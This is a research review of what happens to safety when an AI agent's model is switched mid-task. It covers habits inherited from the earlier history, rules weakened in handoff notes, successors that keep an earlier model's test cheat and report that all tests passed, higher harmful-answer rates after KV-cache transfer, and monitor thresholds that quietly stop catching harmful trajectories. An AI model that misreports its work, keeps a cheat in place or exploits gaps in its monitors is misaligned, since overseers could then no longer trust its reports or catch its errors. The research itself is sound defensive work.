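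Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, switched between models from different companies and found that the direction of the switch mattered in a similar way. They either put the earlier conversation directly into the second model's context or saved it in a log file that the model could search. On a benchmark of long software tasks, they switched from the small Qwen3.8-27B to Kimi K3 three-quarters of the way through Qwen's usual run. Kimi solved 37.2% of tasks with the history in its context and 50.4% with the log file. When they switched from Kimi to Qwen after 30% of Kimi's run, Qwen solved 69.9% with the history in its context and 56.6% with the log file. Results were mixed when Qwen took over from GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues suspect that this is partly because OpenAI does not expose Sol's full reasoning, so Qwen had less to build on.

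### New model, old habits

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in how the second model works, which pass rates don't measure. It used projects made up of several linked sessions. In one kind, the agent bought six compatible products on a shared budget, one per session. In another, it added travelers one at a time to a trip plan, and in a third, it answered a hard question through a series of web searches.

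The model changed about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the sessions, and by default the new model received everything the old one had written, including its reasoning. Because the switches fell between sessions, they were less abrupt than a failover in the middle of a job. Choi and colleagues needed models whose reasoning is fully visible, which ruled out current Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

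Performance depended heavily on which model had done the earlier sessions. Qwen3.5-27B bought the right product in 62.1% of the remaining shopping sessions when it had done the earlier ones itself, but in only 28.7% when the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B had done them. The smaller model improved from 12.9% to 47.5% when it took over from the larger one.

Earlier mistakes explain part of this, since a wrong purchase can make later ones harder. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where both models had succeeded and failed in the same earlier sessions. The large model's loss shrank from 33 points to 14.5, and the small model's gain shrank from 35 to 23.5. So earlier success and failure do not account for the whole effect. However, the matched comparison covers only 45 of the 150 shopping projects, and two models that fail in the same session may still have bought different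 wrong products.

To find out whether the new model had picked up the old one's habits, they measured features of its reasoning and actions, such as the length of its search queries. For a switch from A to B, let v(A) and v(B) be the average value of a feature when each model continues its own history, and v(A→B) its value when B continues A's. The normalized shift is

π(A→B) = (v(A→B) − v(B)) / (v(A) − v(B))

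A shift of 0 means that B works as it does alone, and a shift of 1 means that it works as A does. A negative shift means that B moved away from A's habit, and a shift above 1 means that B moved past it. The table shows four habits from the shopping projects and identifies the two Qwen models by size.

| Habit | 4B alone | 27B alone | Shift of 27B after 4B | Shift of 4B after 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
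| Words per search query | 3.8 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Sessions in which the model adds up costs or tracks the budget | 12% | 32% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Model calls that mention checking or confirming | 25% | 32% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Sessions that end without a purchase | 17% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The large model's queries averaged 8.2 words when it worked alone. A shift of 85% of the way toward 3.8 words means they shrank to about 4.5 words after it inherited the small model's history. The share of sessions in which it kept track of the budget fell from 32% to about 15%. Tracking the budget is the sort of habit that would stop the refund agent from exceeding its $100 limit in several small payments.

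After inheriting the small model's history, the large model also left about 14% of sessions without buying anything, up from 1%. The small model hardly improved in this respect after inheriting the large model's history. Bad habits do not always spread more easily than good ones, however. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another strong model, inherited the same small model's history and still completed nearly all its purchases.

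The result on checking is the most relevant to safety and needs the most caution. The measure counts words such as "verify", "check" and "make sure" in the model's reasoning, not actual checks. The two models also differed by only seven points to begin with, so a shift of 0.99 covers nearly the whole gap between them but is still a small change in frequency.

Choi and colleagues picked features on which the two Qwen models differed clearly, and they left out comparisons where two models were too close for the ratio to be stable. The shifts therefore describe what happened to habits that distinguished the models, not how much of a model's behavior in general comes from its history. Habits also passed between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which were about equally good at shopping, so a difference in strength can't be the only reason habits carry over.

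### Pruning, summarizing and DASH

Choi and colleagues tested two ways an operator might pass on the facts in a history without the old model's habits. Pruning removed the old model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. Summarizing replaced each earlier session with a summary, always written by Qwen3.5-27B.

Pruning and summaries both reduced the transfer of habits, though not equally for every habit. After pruning, the large model tracked its budget about as often as it did alone, but its queries stayed short, with a shift in length of 0.70. The old queries were still in the history for it to copy. With summaries, that shift fell to 0.46.

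The effect on performance depended on which model took over. The table shows the share of remaining sessions completed correctly, averaged across the three kinds of project.

| Switch | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries | New model with its own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B → Qwen 27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% | 43.3% |
| Qwen 4B → DeepSeek | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 27B → Qwen 4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% | 12.2% |
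| DeepSeek → Qwen 4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |

Stronger models did best with summaries of the weaker model's work, though still worse than if they had done the earlier sessions themselves. The small model did best with the stronger model's full history. Without the reasoning in that history, it lost nearly all the benefit of taking over from Qwen3.5-27B.

In commercial products, the new model often cannot read the old one's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's API drops reasoning that the new model can't read, so some fallbacks probably resemble the pruned condition more than the full one. The fallback model would then have the primary model's actions without the thinking that made them useful. The loss may depend on the kind of work, since removing the reasoning greatly hurt performance in shopping and trip planning but made almost no difference in web search.

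Choi and colleagues used these results to build DASH (Direction- and Authorship-aware Summarization of History), a method for agents that switch models repeatedly. When a stronger model takes over, DASH summarizes the weaker model's sessions and keeps the stronger model's own sessions word for word. When a weaker model takes over, it receives the history unchanged, including any earlier summaries.

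DASH was tested with four pairs of models, two kinds of project and both starting orders, with three switches per project. It beat passing on the full history in all 16 combinations, by between 0.6 and 18.6 points. A simpler method, which summarized everything whenever a stronger model took over, did nearly as well, and DASH beat it in 11 of the 16. Each result comes from a single run. The advantage over the full history is still fairly convincing, but the advantage over the simpler method is much less so. DASH requires the harness to record which model wrote each part of the history.

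### History as evidence and as example

One explanation fits most of these results. An inherited history records the user's wishes, the facts found so far and the actions already taken. It also serves as an example of how to do the task, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their context. A strong model's history is useful both as a record and as an example, so a weaker model does best when it gets the full history. A weak model's history may contain useful facts but also poor methods and mistaken conclusions, so a stronger model can do better with less of it.

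In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same unfinished tasks with different amounts of history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks with the full history, 52.1% with an organized record of facts, decisions and completed actions, and 44.7% with only the latest messages. The other five models also did best with the full history. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a successor that has only a note written for it misses 19% to 48% of the benefit that a model gets from its own history.

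Studies without any switch support the idea that models treat their history as an example to follow. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents imitate their own earlier responses even when a new situation calls for something different. Periodically clearing most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score across eight environments from 54.4 to 68.9. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their history contains more mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier errors can mislead even a model that was initially confident of the right answer.

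The log-file experiment is also consistent with this. Kimi had access to the same commands and results in both conditions, but it did better when they were in a file than when they appeared as its own earlier turns. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Kimi may also have read less of the material when it was in a file.

None of the switching studies fully separates imitation from other causes. A weak model's history can also hinder the next model because it contains a wrong conclusion or is long. Reasoning may protect a model somewhat, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that models no longer tend to repeat past errors when they think before they answer. But the models in the shopping and travel projects reasoned before acting and still picked up their predecessors' habits.

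A model can occasionally do better with a weaker model's history than with its own. On physics problems, DeepSeek scored 52.7% when it continued from Qwen3.5-4B's history and 44.9% when it continued from its own. With Qwen's history, it hit the answer-length limit less than half as often, which may explain the improvement. There were only 20 physics projects, so the difference could be due to chance.

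### A hypothesis about caution and carelessness

If a model picks up search and budgeting habits from its history, it may pick up caution or carelessness in the same way. This is a hypothesis, since the three switching studies did not measure harmful actions. Suppose the refund agent's primary model has checked the tracking number before each decision. A fallback model that would normally skip this step might keep doing it, and would then be safer in this task than its solo tests suggest.

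By the same reasoning, switching back to the primary model also carries a risk. If the fallback model has approved several refunds without checking anything, the primary model continues from that history and might do the same. An operator is likely to miss this risk because the primary model has passed safety tests, but those tests would not have included such a history.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that several models that kept to an assigned goal when working alone drifted from it after inheriting a weaker model's history, although GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. But developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests and resist planted instructions, and a bad example may change that behaviour less easily than it changes the length of a model's search queries.

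Even if the hypothesis is right, an operator can't simply apply the advice from the performance studies. DASH treats the model that completes more tasks as the one to imitate, but that model may not be the more careful one. Dropping a weaker model's history worked for coding agents because the edited files were still there to inspect. An agent that sends money or email may leave no record of its actions outside its history.

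*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt when another model takes over. The new model may pay again if it restarts the task, or fail to send the receipt if it assumes the task is finished. A summary that lists the payment would help, but it would not prevent every error. In the takeover tests by Li, Maeda and colleagues, models repeated an address change in 2 of 114 runs even though their notes recorded it as done. Repeating an address change is harmless, but a refund agent that repeated refunds at that rate would pay about one customer in sixty twice.

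## Experiments that switch models: rule-following and refusals

No published study has measured how often an agent refuses harmful requests after a real failover in the middle of a task. Some experiments from 2026 replace the model but leave out its predecessor's work, and others give a model a history of bad behavior without switching models during the task.

### One persona on three models

Kang and colleagues tested whether an agent keeps following workplace rules when its model changes. They took one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains in PACT, a benchmark that pressures AI assistants to break company rules. Each scenario had eight versions: four pressure settings (none, urgency, a manager, or an argument that the rule did not apply), each with and without an explicit order to comply. They ran three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) on all 96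 versions five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs.

In the baseline condition, every model received the same persona and memories. The persona described an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the memories recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure, such as a manager's request to skip a verification step. The reload condition repeated the baseline in a new session to show how much the results vary by chance. The naked condition removed the persona and memories but kept the scenario's rules. The anchored condition added a paragraph stating that the model's backend had recently changed but its identity and values had not. The paragraph also instructed the model to return to that identity and those values if it noticed drift.

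Each run had three turns. In the first, the model described how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. In the second, it chose from a fixed list of actions in the scenario, and in the third, it responded to someone who challenged its choice. A separate model judged the answers.

| Model | Complied after the challenge (baseline) | Effect of persona and memories | Effect of anchoring paragraph |
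|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | +5.8 points | −1.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points | −0.6 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points | +1.5 points |

Reloading the same model changed its compliance by less than one point. Kang and colleagues found significant drift in two of the three model pairs. Gemma differed from GLM by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2) and from DeepSeek by 2.5 points (0.1 to 5.3). GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, which is within the variation between reloads.

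These differences look small partly because all three models usually complied. Switching from Gemma to GLM raises the violation rate from 2.9% to 6.2%, which an operator in a regulated business would probably care about. But the statistical evidence is weak. Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a rough correction for three pairs would leave the Gemma–GLM difference borderline and the Gemma–DeepSeek difference not significant. The 96 test items are also all variations on only 12 scenarios.

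The evidence is stronger that the persona helps some models more than others. Without the persona and memories, Gemma complied about 91% of the time, less than either of the other models. With them, it complied more than both. Gemma's gain was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule did not apply. The other two models showed no significant benefit under any kind of pressure. If the shop had written a careful persona for its refund agent and tested it on Gemma, it could lose most of the benefit by switching to GLM, even though the harness would give GLM the same text.

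The anchoring paragraph had no significant effect on any model. Ganz and colleagues similarly found that telling the new model in a coding agent that another model had done the earlier work barely helped. Both tests used a single generic message, so a more specific one might work better.

The main limitation for switches during a task is that no model took over another's work, so the experiment does not measure the history effect. The experiment also used multiple-choice answers, and an agent that picks the right option from a list might still make the wrong tool call.

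### Saying and doing

Before seeing the scenario, every model in every condition promised to follow the rules. The judge scored the strength of each promise from 1 to 5, and every run scored at least 4. The models' baseline averages ranged from 4.90 to 4.98. Kang and colleagues call the difference between these promises and the later choices a say-do gap. Because every run began with a strong promise, the gap equals the rate of violations, and the promises didn't predict which model would break the rules more often.

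If a shop asked each possible fallback model whether it would respect the $100 limit, all of them would therefore probably answer "yes". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a harder question, such as asking the model to recall the policy for a specific case, might distinguish the models better. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap between refusing in chat and refraining from a tool call, and in both cases a model's written answers are a poor substitute for observing its actions.

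### Whether a safety rule in memory survives

Many agents keep a memory outside the model, so a replacement model inherits whatever the previous one stored there. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared four ways of storing the same history. The first kept the full transcript. The second cut the transcript into pieces and retrieved the most relevant ones for each question. The third kept notes that a model wrote itself. The fourth was a fixed-schema knowledge graph, which holds records such as "project A, deadline, Friday" in a format that every model shares.

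The experiment used 48 invented histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so that a model could not answer from general knowledge. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote notes and records, then answered questions using both its own and the other's.

| Format | Llama, own memory | Llama, Qwen's memory | Qwen, own memory | Qwen, Llama's memory |
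|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-schema records | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Fixed-schema records carried over almost perfectly after the switch, although the schema suited these questions unusually well. With notes, the result depended mostly on which model had written them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%. An agent that switched from Llama to Qwen would therefore do slightly worse than before (33.9% instead of 37.6%), even though Qwen does much better than Llama when each uses its own notes. The average effect across both directions was close to zero, so reporting only the average would have hidden this drop.

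Switching models leaves the content of the full transcript and the retrieved pieces intact, because neither depends on a model's writing. Retrieval has a different weakness: it relies on an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. When Goyal and Ray upgraded that model but re-indexed only half of the stored pieces, the system reported no error, but accuracy rose by only 5.0 points, compared with 11.9 when everything was re-indexed.

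Repairing Llama's or Qwen's notes by rewriting them without the original transcript did not restore the new model to 90% of its normal performance in any of the 48 histories. With the transcript, Qwen reached that level in 34 histories, but Llama reached it in none because it ran out of output space before finishing.

Goyal and Ray tested recall of facts, not obedience to rules. Safety rules are at least as vulnerable to a switch, since the new model cannot follow a rule that the previous model left out of its notes. The refund agent's $100 limit is safer because it is in the system prompt, which the harness passes on unchanged. But if a manager writes at step 7 that this customer's refunds need approval, that rule exists only in the history, and a summary or set of notes could omit it.

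A handoff note can also mention a rule without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs in which one agent had correctly identified a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. Another model call wrote a handoff note, and an executor that could not see the original policy chose the next action. In one example, the note described the approval as a formality that should not delay the work. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and sent the document anyway.

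When the note contained the complete stop condition, the executor never took the forbidden action. In the study's "normal handoff", every note weakened the condition, and the executor took the forbidden action in 54.2% of cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues then gave 64 weakened notes to each of two executors, which took the forbidden action in 85.2% of cases. The rate fell to zero after they restored four details: that the action must stop, what condition was unmet, who could resolve it and what the agent could safely do instead.

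The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related comparison, adding it alone reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left the rate at 73.4%. Telling the executor to check for authorization also worked well, with a rate of 1.6%, but the notes were still defective, and the next agent to read them might not have the same instruction.

These rates are probably much higher than an operator would see in practice. The baseline instructions told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to treat caveats as reasons to stop. Several of the handoff styles deliberately put pressure on the stop condition. The handoffs were also between roles in a workflow, not between a primary model and its fallback. Still, Choi and colleagues found that summaries often help a stronger model that takes over from a weaker one, so operators have a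 reason to use them. An operator who does should check that a summary preserves "do not refund until the manager approves" as an order rather than as background information.

### Taking over from a model that has misbehaved

The test closest to a mid-task switch gives a model an unfinished session in which a weaker model has already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 such tasks in a teamwork benchmark. To pass, the new model has to find and fix the problem, tell its teammates and describe the work honestly. Each model's score counts only tasks it can solve alone.

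The benchmark also measures whether a model resists a teammate who pushes for an unsafe shortcut and whether it reports a teammate's misconduct. Many models did far better on those tests than on takeovers.

| Model | Resists unsafe pressure | Reports misconduct | Passes takeover tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 100% | 84% |
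| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 100% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 85% | 55% |

The first five models in the table, which Wu and colleagues call frontier models, passed 81% of takeovers on average, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Most failures involved code. These models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those 56 the cheat was still in the final version.

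Often the new model noticed the cheat and kept it. In one task, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so the program would pass a faulty test. Opus 5.5 took over, described the test as containing a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. In a similar task, where the earlier model had edited the test itself, Opus restored the test and Astra left the edit in place. Because there were so few tasks, the ranking of individual models is less reliable than the general drop.

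Showing the new model a list of file changes helped it remove one kind of cheat, an edited test, which survived in 1 of 18 runs with the list and 17 of 18 without it. Code that handled one test input as a special case was harder to remove. It survived in 16 of 24 runs with the list and 22 of 24 without it.

These results fit the worry that a model can inherit carelessness, but they don't establish it. Taking over a task is harder than starting afresh, because the model has to find and undo the earlier model's mistake as well as do the work. Leaving a cheat in place is also different from committing a new one. For the refund agent, the comparable failure would be a false record that someone had verified the damage. A new model could notice this, mention it and still close the case without correcting the record. The earlier model in these tests is always the weaker one, so the results are most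 relevant to a primary model that resumes work after a weak fallback.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tests whether a model chooses another harmful action when the record already contains three harmful decisions, such as buying a leaked exam and studying from it. In each of 100 scenarios, the model picks one of four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. Under a neutral system prompt, six of the 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe step. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 48% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 76%.

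So if a primary model has behaved harmfully before an outage, the choice of fallback could determine whether the harm continues. The exact rates are less reliable. Gemini's rate fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options, and many models' results changed greatly with different instructions in the system prompt. The histories were short and written by hand, and each model made a single choice without carrying it out. No test paired the neutral prompt with a harmless history, so the results do not show how much of Gemini's 76% came from the bad example.

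Developers and government institutes run related tests with prefills, which are passages placed in a conversation as if the model had written them. Anthropic reports in its Sonnet 5 system card that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment but became slightly more susceptible to prefills. An operator who switched from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would get better behavior in general, but the new model might be slightly more easily influenced by bad behavior earlier in the conversation.

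Models can sometimes tell that they did not write a prefill. Research published by UK AISI found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign, while a mismatch in preferences mainly affected whether it went back to the answer it would normally give. A fallback model might therefore recognize that another model wrote the first 11 steps and still continue in the same way.

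This awareness is a problem for most prefill tests because they depend on the model believing that it wrote the text. After a real failover, another model did write the earlier text, so a model that notices this is reacting to its true situation. But UK AISI also found that models' reactions in realistic agent tasks depended on hidden formatting quirks, so a failover test would need to reproduce the exact format in which the harness passes on the history.

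Such tests are still uncommon. *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* (2026), a post by a research fellow working with UK AISI staff, describes tests of whether a model continues, corrects or ignores misconduct already in its context. According to the post, frontier developers rarely report results of this kind. Its author was helping to build a broader test that covers several ways misconduct can spread, including through memory files, summaries and shared code.

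### Passing internal state instead of text

All of these handoffs pass text, but researchers are also developing a faster method that passes a model's internal state. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each piece in a key-value cache so that it does not have to process the text again for every new word. A cache normally works only in the model that produced it, but a trained converter, called a mapper, can translate it for another model. The second model then answers without having processed most of the conversation itself.

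In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how passing the cache from a smaller model to a larger one affects refusals. They sent 240 plainly worded harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark through pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Combining the model pairs with four kinds of mapper and two sets of training data for each mapper gave 24 settings. They compared the larger model's answers with its answers when it read the requests directly.

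The larger model gave harmful answers significantly more often in 13 of the 24 settings, although both models had normal safety training and nobody was attacking the system. In the worst case, the larger Ministral model's rate of harmful answers rose from 25.0% to 49.6%. In seven of the 13 settings, the larger model's rate was also significantly higher than the smaller model's, so the smaller model's weaker refusals do not fully explain the increase.

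However, four of the eight Llama settings produced significantly fewer harmful answers, by up to 15.8 points, though only two of these reductions held when Baser and colleagues changed how the model selected its words. When the larger model passed its cache to the smaller one, harmful answers rose in 15 of 24 settings. Between model families, they rose in four of six settings, by up to 32.9 points.

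Damage to the model's general ability does not seem to explain the increase. The mappers lowered scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, but those that lowered the mathematics scores most did not lead to more harmful answers. Baser and colleagues suggest that safety training works through a model's internal representation of a request, and a model that receives a converted cache has not built that representation itself.

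An ordinary failover avoids this problem because the harness sends the history as text and the fallback model reads it with its own weights. These figures therefore do not predict how today's agents behave after an outage. They would matter to an operator who adopted cache transfer to save time or money. The second model might then refuse at a different rate than it did in ordinary testing, even with the same models, system prompt and conversation text.

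## What a model switch does to monitors and their alarm thresholds

An agent may make new mistakes after a model switch. Whether the monitor catches them depends largely on its alarm threshold, which the operator has usually calibrated on the primary model.

### How a good threshold goes wrong

To set a threshold, an operator runs the agent on harmless tasks, scores each trajectory and picks a value that only a chosen share of the scores exceed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical ways of doing this and found that a single fixed threshold is simple and effective, although the quality of the scores limits how well the monitor can work.

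Suppose the shop's monitor gives each trajectory one score, with higher scores for more suspicious behavior. With the primary model, harmless trajectories average 0 and harmful ones average 3. The fallback model explains its refunds differently, so its harmless trajectories average 0.5 and its harmful ones average 2. Within each of these four groups, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

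| | Primary model, threshold 2.33 | Fallback model, threshold 2.33 | Fallback model, threshold 2.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks that raise an alarm | 1% | 3.4% | 1% |
| Harmful tasks that raise an alarm | 75% | 37% | 20% |

The shop can see the extra false alarms, because someone has to deal with them, but not the drop in detection, because a missed harmful task raises no alarm. Staff may respond by raising the threshold to 2.83 to get back to 1% false alarms, but the monitor then catches only 20% of the fallback model's harmful tasks. If the fallback model handles just 2% of tasks, nobody would notice the extra false alarms either, because the overall false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%.

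Researchers usually summarize a monitor with its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful task scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In this example, it falls from 0.98 to 0.86. But a threshold can fail even if the AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, and shifting them all equally doesn't change the ranking. Suppose all of the fallback model's scores were one point lower than the primary model's, averaging −1 for harmless tasks and 2 for harmful ones. The AUROC would still be 0.98, but the old threshold would catch only 37% of harmful tasks. If all the scores were one point higher instead, 9% of harmless tasks would raise an alarm.

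False alarms also add up when a monitor scores every step separately. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent steps. For the refund agent, a 1% rate per step gives a 26% chance over 30 steps. If the fallback model takes over at step 12 and the rate rises to 3.4%, the chance over the whole task is 53%. Steps in one task tend to resemble each other, so the true chances are probably lower.

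### Thresholds that fail with the same model

Thresholds are fragile even when the model stays the same. Gao tested a monitor for one agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. The monitor was a probe, a small classifier that used the model's internal activity to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if the probe flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely.

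Gao used 100 cases to set a probe's alarm threshold, which should have kept false alarms below 10%. On new tasks, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.67%). If the new tasks had been like the old ones, the probability of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. Another version of the probe ranked individual attempts well (AUROC 0.92), but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction.

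In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chat model's internal activity. They chose thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. The detector they studied most closely raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the chat model.

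Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 3% and 5.4%, but the detector still missed many attacks. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. When scores are bunched together like this, a small shift in the scores or the threshold can determine whether a monitor catches nearly all of one kind of attack or almost none.

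Both studies changed only the data each threshold was applied to, so neither measures the effect of a model switch. They do suggest that when a monitor gets worse after a switch, the new model may not be the only cause. A safety filter, for example, switches the model just when the material has become unusual, so the data and the model change together.

### Text classifiers

A classifier that reads only text can run on any model's output. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of one monitor on many models. It tests nine guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, on replies that ten chat models gave to jailbreak prompts. The table shows the range for four guards. F1 combines the share of harmful replies a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are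 correct, and 100 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a guard's confidence and how often it is right.

| Guard model | F1, worst and best chat model | Calibration error, best and worst chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 44.4 (Llama 2), 74.6 (Koala) | 10.5 (Llama 2), 49.4 (Solar) |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 60.0 (Llama 2), 91.2 (Starling) | 17.1 (Qwen), 36.5 (Koala) |
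| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6 (Llama 2), 100 (Qwen) | 6.4 (Qwen), 26.7 (Koala) |
| WildGuard | 80.0 (Llama 2), 94.5 (Zephyr) | 9.2 (Qwen), 37.3 (Koala) |

The same Llama-Guard confidence score meant something quite different for replies from Llama 2 than for replies from Solar. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on replies from a single source do worse on unfamiliar models. WildGuard and HarmBench-Llama, which learned from a wider mix of models, had higher F1 scores.

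These figures are F1 scores, not false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, and the models are now old. F1 also depends on how many replies are harmful. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, perhaps because it gave so few harmful replies that even a handful of false alarms lowered the score a lot.

Some guards may be less sensitive to a switch because their scores depend heavily on the user's request rather than the model's reply. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reply with a blank, Llama-Guard 3 still gave an average probability of 63% that it was safe if the request was safe, and only 16% if the request was unsafe. Such a guard would give steadier scores across models but would be worse at telling whether the fallback model had refused or complied.

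Xiao (2026) applied the same guardrail to replies from two current models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. The guardrail measures how much of an email agent's reply overlaps with the old emails it has read, since heavy copying can be a sign that a planted instruction is spreading. Each model wrote 192 legitimate replies, and for half of them the user had asked it to quote an email or reuse a template. At the default threshold, the guardrail flagged 36.46% of Luna's replies and 51.04% of Sol's.

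Sol triggered more false alarms than Luna largely because it was better at the tasks. Sol completed 47 of 48 quotation tasks and 46 of 48 template tasks, while Luna completed 22 and 8. The guardrail flagged all of Sol's replies in both groups. Switching to a more competent model can therefore increase false alarms. Blocking the flagged replies would have cut Sol's completed tasks from 188 to 93.

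Xiao also set a stricter threshold on a separate set of legitimate replies from each model. It produced no false alarms on those replies, but on new templates it flagged 7.81% of Luna's legitimate replies and 35.94% of Sol's. This second comparison mixes two changes, because the request templates and email formats were also new. The stricter threshold caught only one of Luna's 19 replies that spread the planted instruction, down from 11 at the default. Sol never spread it, so the experiment can't compare detection between the models.

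### Monitors that read whole trajectories

The evidence is more encouraging for monitors that read an agent's trajectory. *OpenClawBench* (2026) trained a detector to find anomalies in the trajectories of five agent models and tested it on 455 trajectories from a sixth. Its score was only 0.026 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when training had included the sixth model. It flagged 16.0% of the trajectories, the same share that had been labeled anomalous. However, another language model produced those labels, and the result comes from a single training run on controlled tool tasks.

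*Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a monitor to predict from a trajectory whether the agent would succeed. When the monitor was tested on a model missing from its training data, its AUROC averaged 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 when the training data included the tested model. An unfamiliar benchmark lowered performance much more than an unfamiliar model did, to the level of an untrained monitor or worse. An operator who trains a monitor on several possible fallback models may avoid much of the loss in ranking accuracy, but the AUROC figures do not show whether the same alarm threshold would still work after a switch.

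Neither experiment switched models within a trajectory. If the refund agent switched models at step 12, its monitor would read 11 steps in the primary model's style and 19 in the fallback model's. Calibration data from either model alone would not include this mixture.

Many operators use an off-the-shelf language model as a judge instead of training a monitor, and some ask the agent to review its own actions. When the agent reviews itself, a model switch replaces both the agent and its reviewer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rate an action as safer when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation. The effect was strongest for actions they had actually generated. When models rated the correctness of their own code in a fresh prompt, their ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly,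 with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when they gave the rating in the next turn of the same conversation. In one setting, the bias made models five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction.

A fallback model that reviews a refund from step 11 is judging another model's work, so it might be stricter than the primary model would have been. When it reviews its own refund at step 15, the bias toward its own work could return in full. Tests on saved examples from other models would not reveal this, and Khullar and colleagues warn that such tests can make self-review look more reliable than it is. The bias seems to come from the action's position in the conversation, and telling a model that it wrote something had little effect. A separate judge that receives the action in a fresh prompt should therefore be much less affected, even if a failover puts the agent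 and the judge on the same model.

### Monitors of written reasoning

A monitor of written reasoning looks for signs of harmful intent in what a model writes before it acts, so it can work only if the model writes its reasoning in a readable form. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies illegible, encoded or unwritten reasoning as a main cause of failure. Some experimental designs reason entirely in internal numbers, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this limits what anyone can observe.

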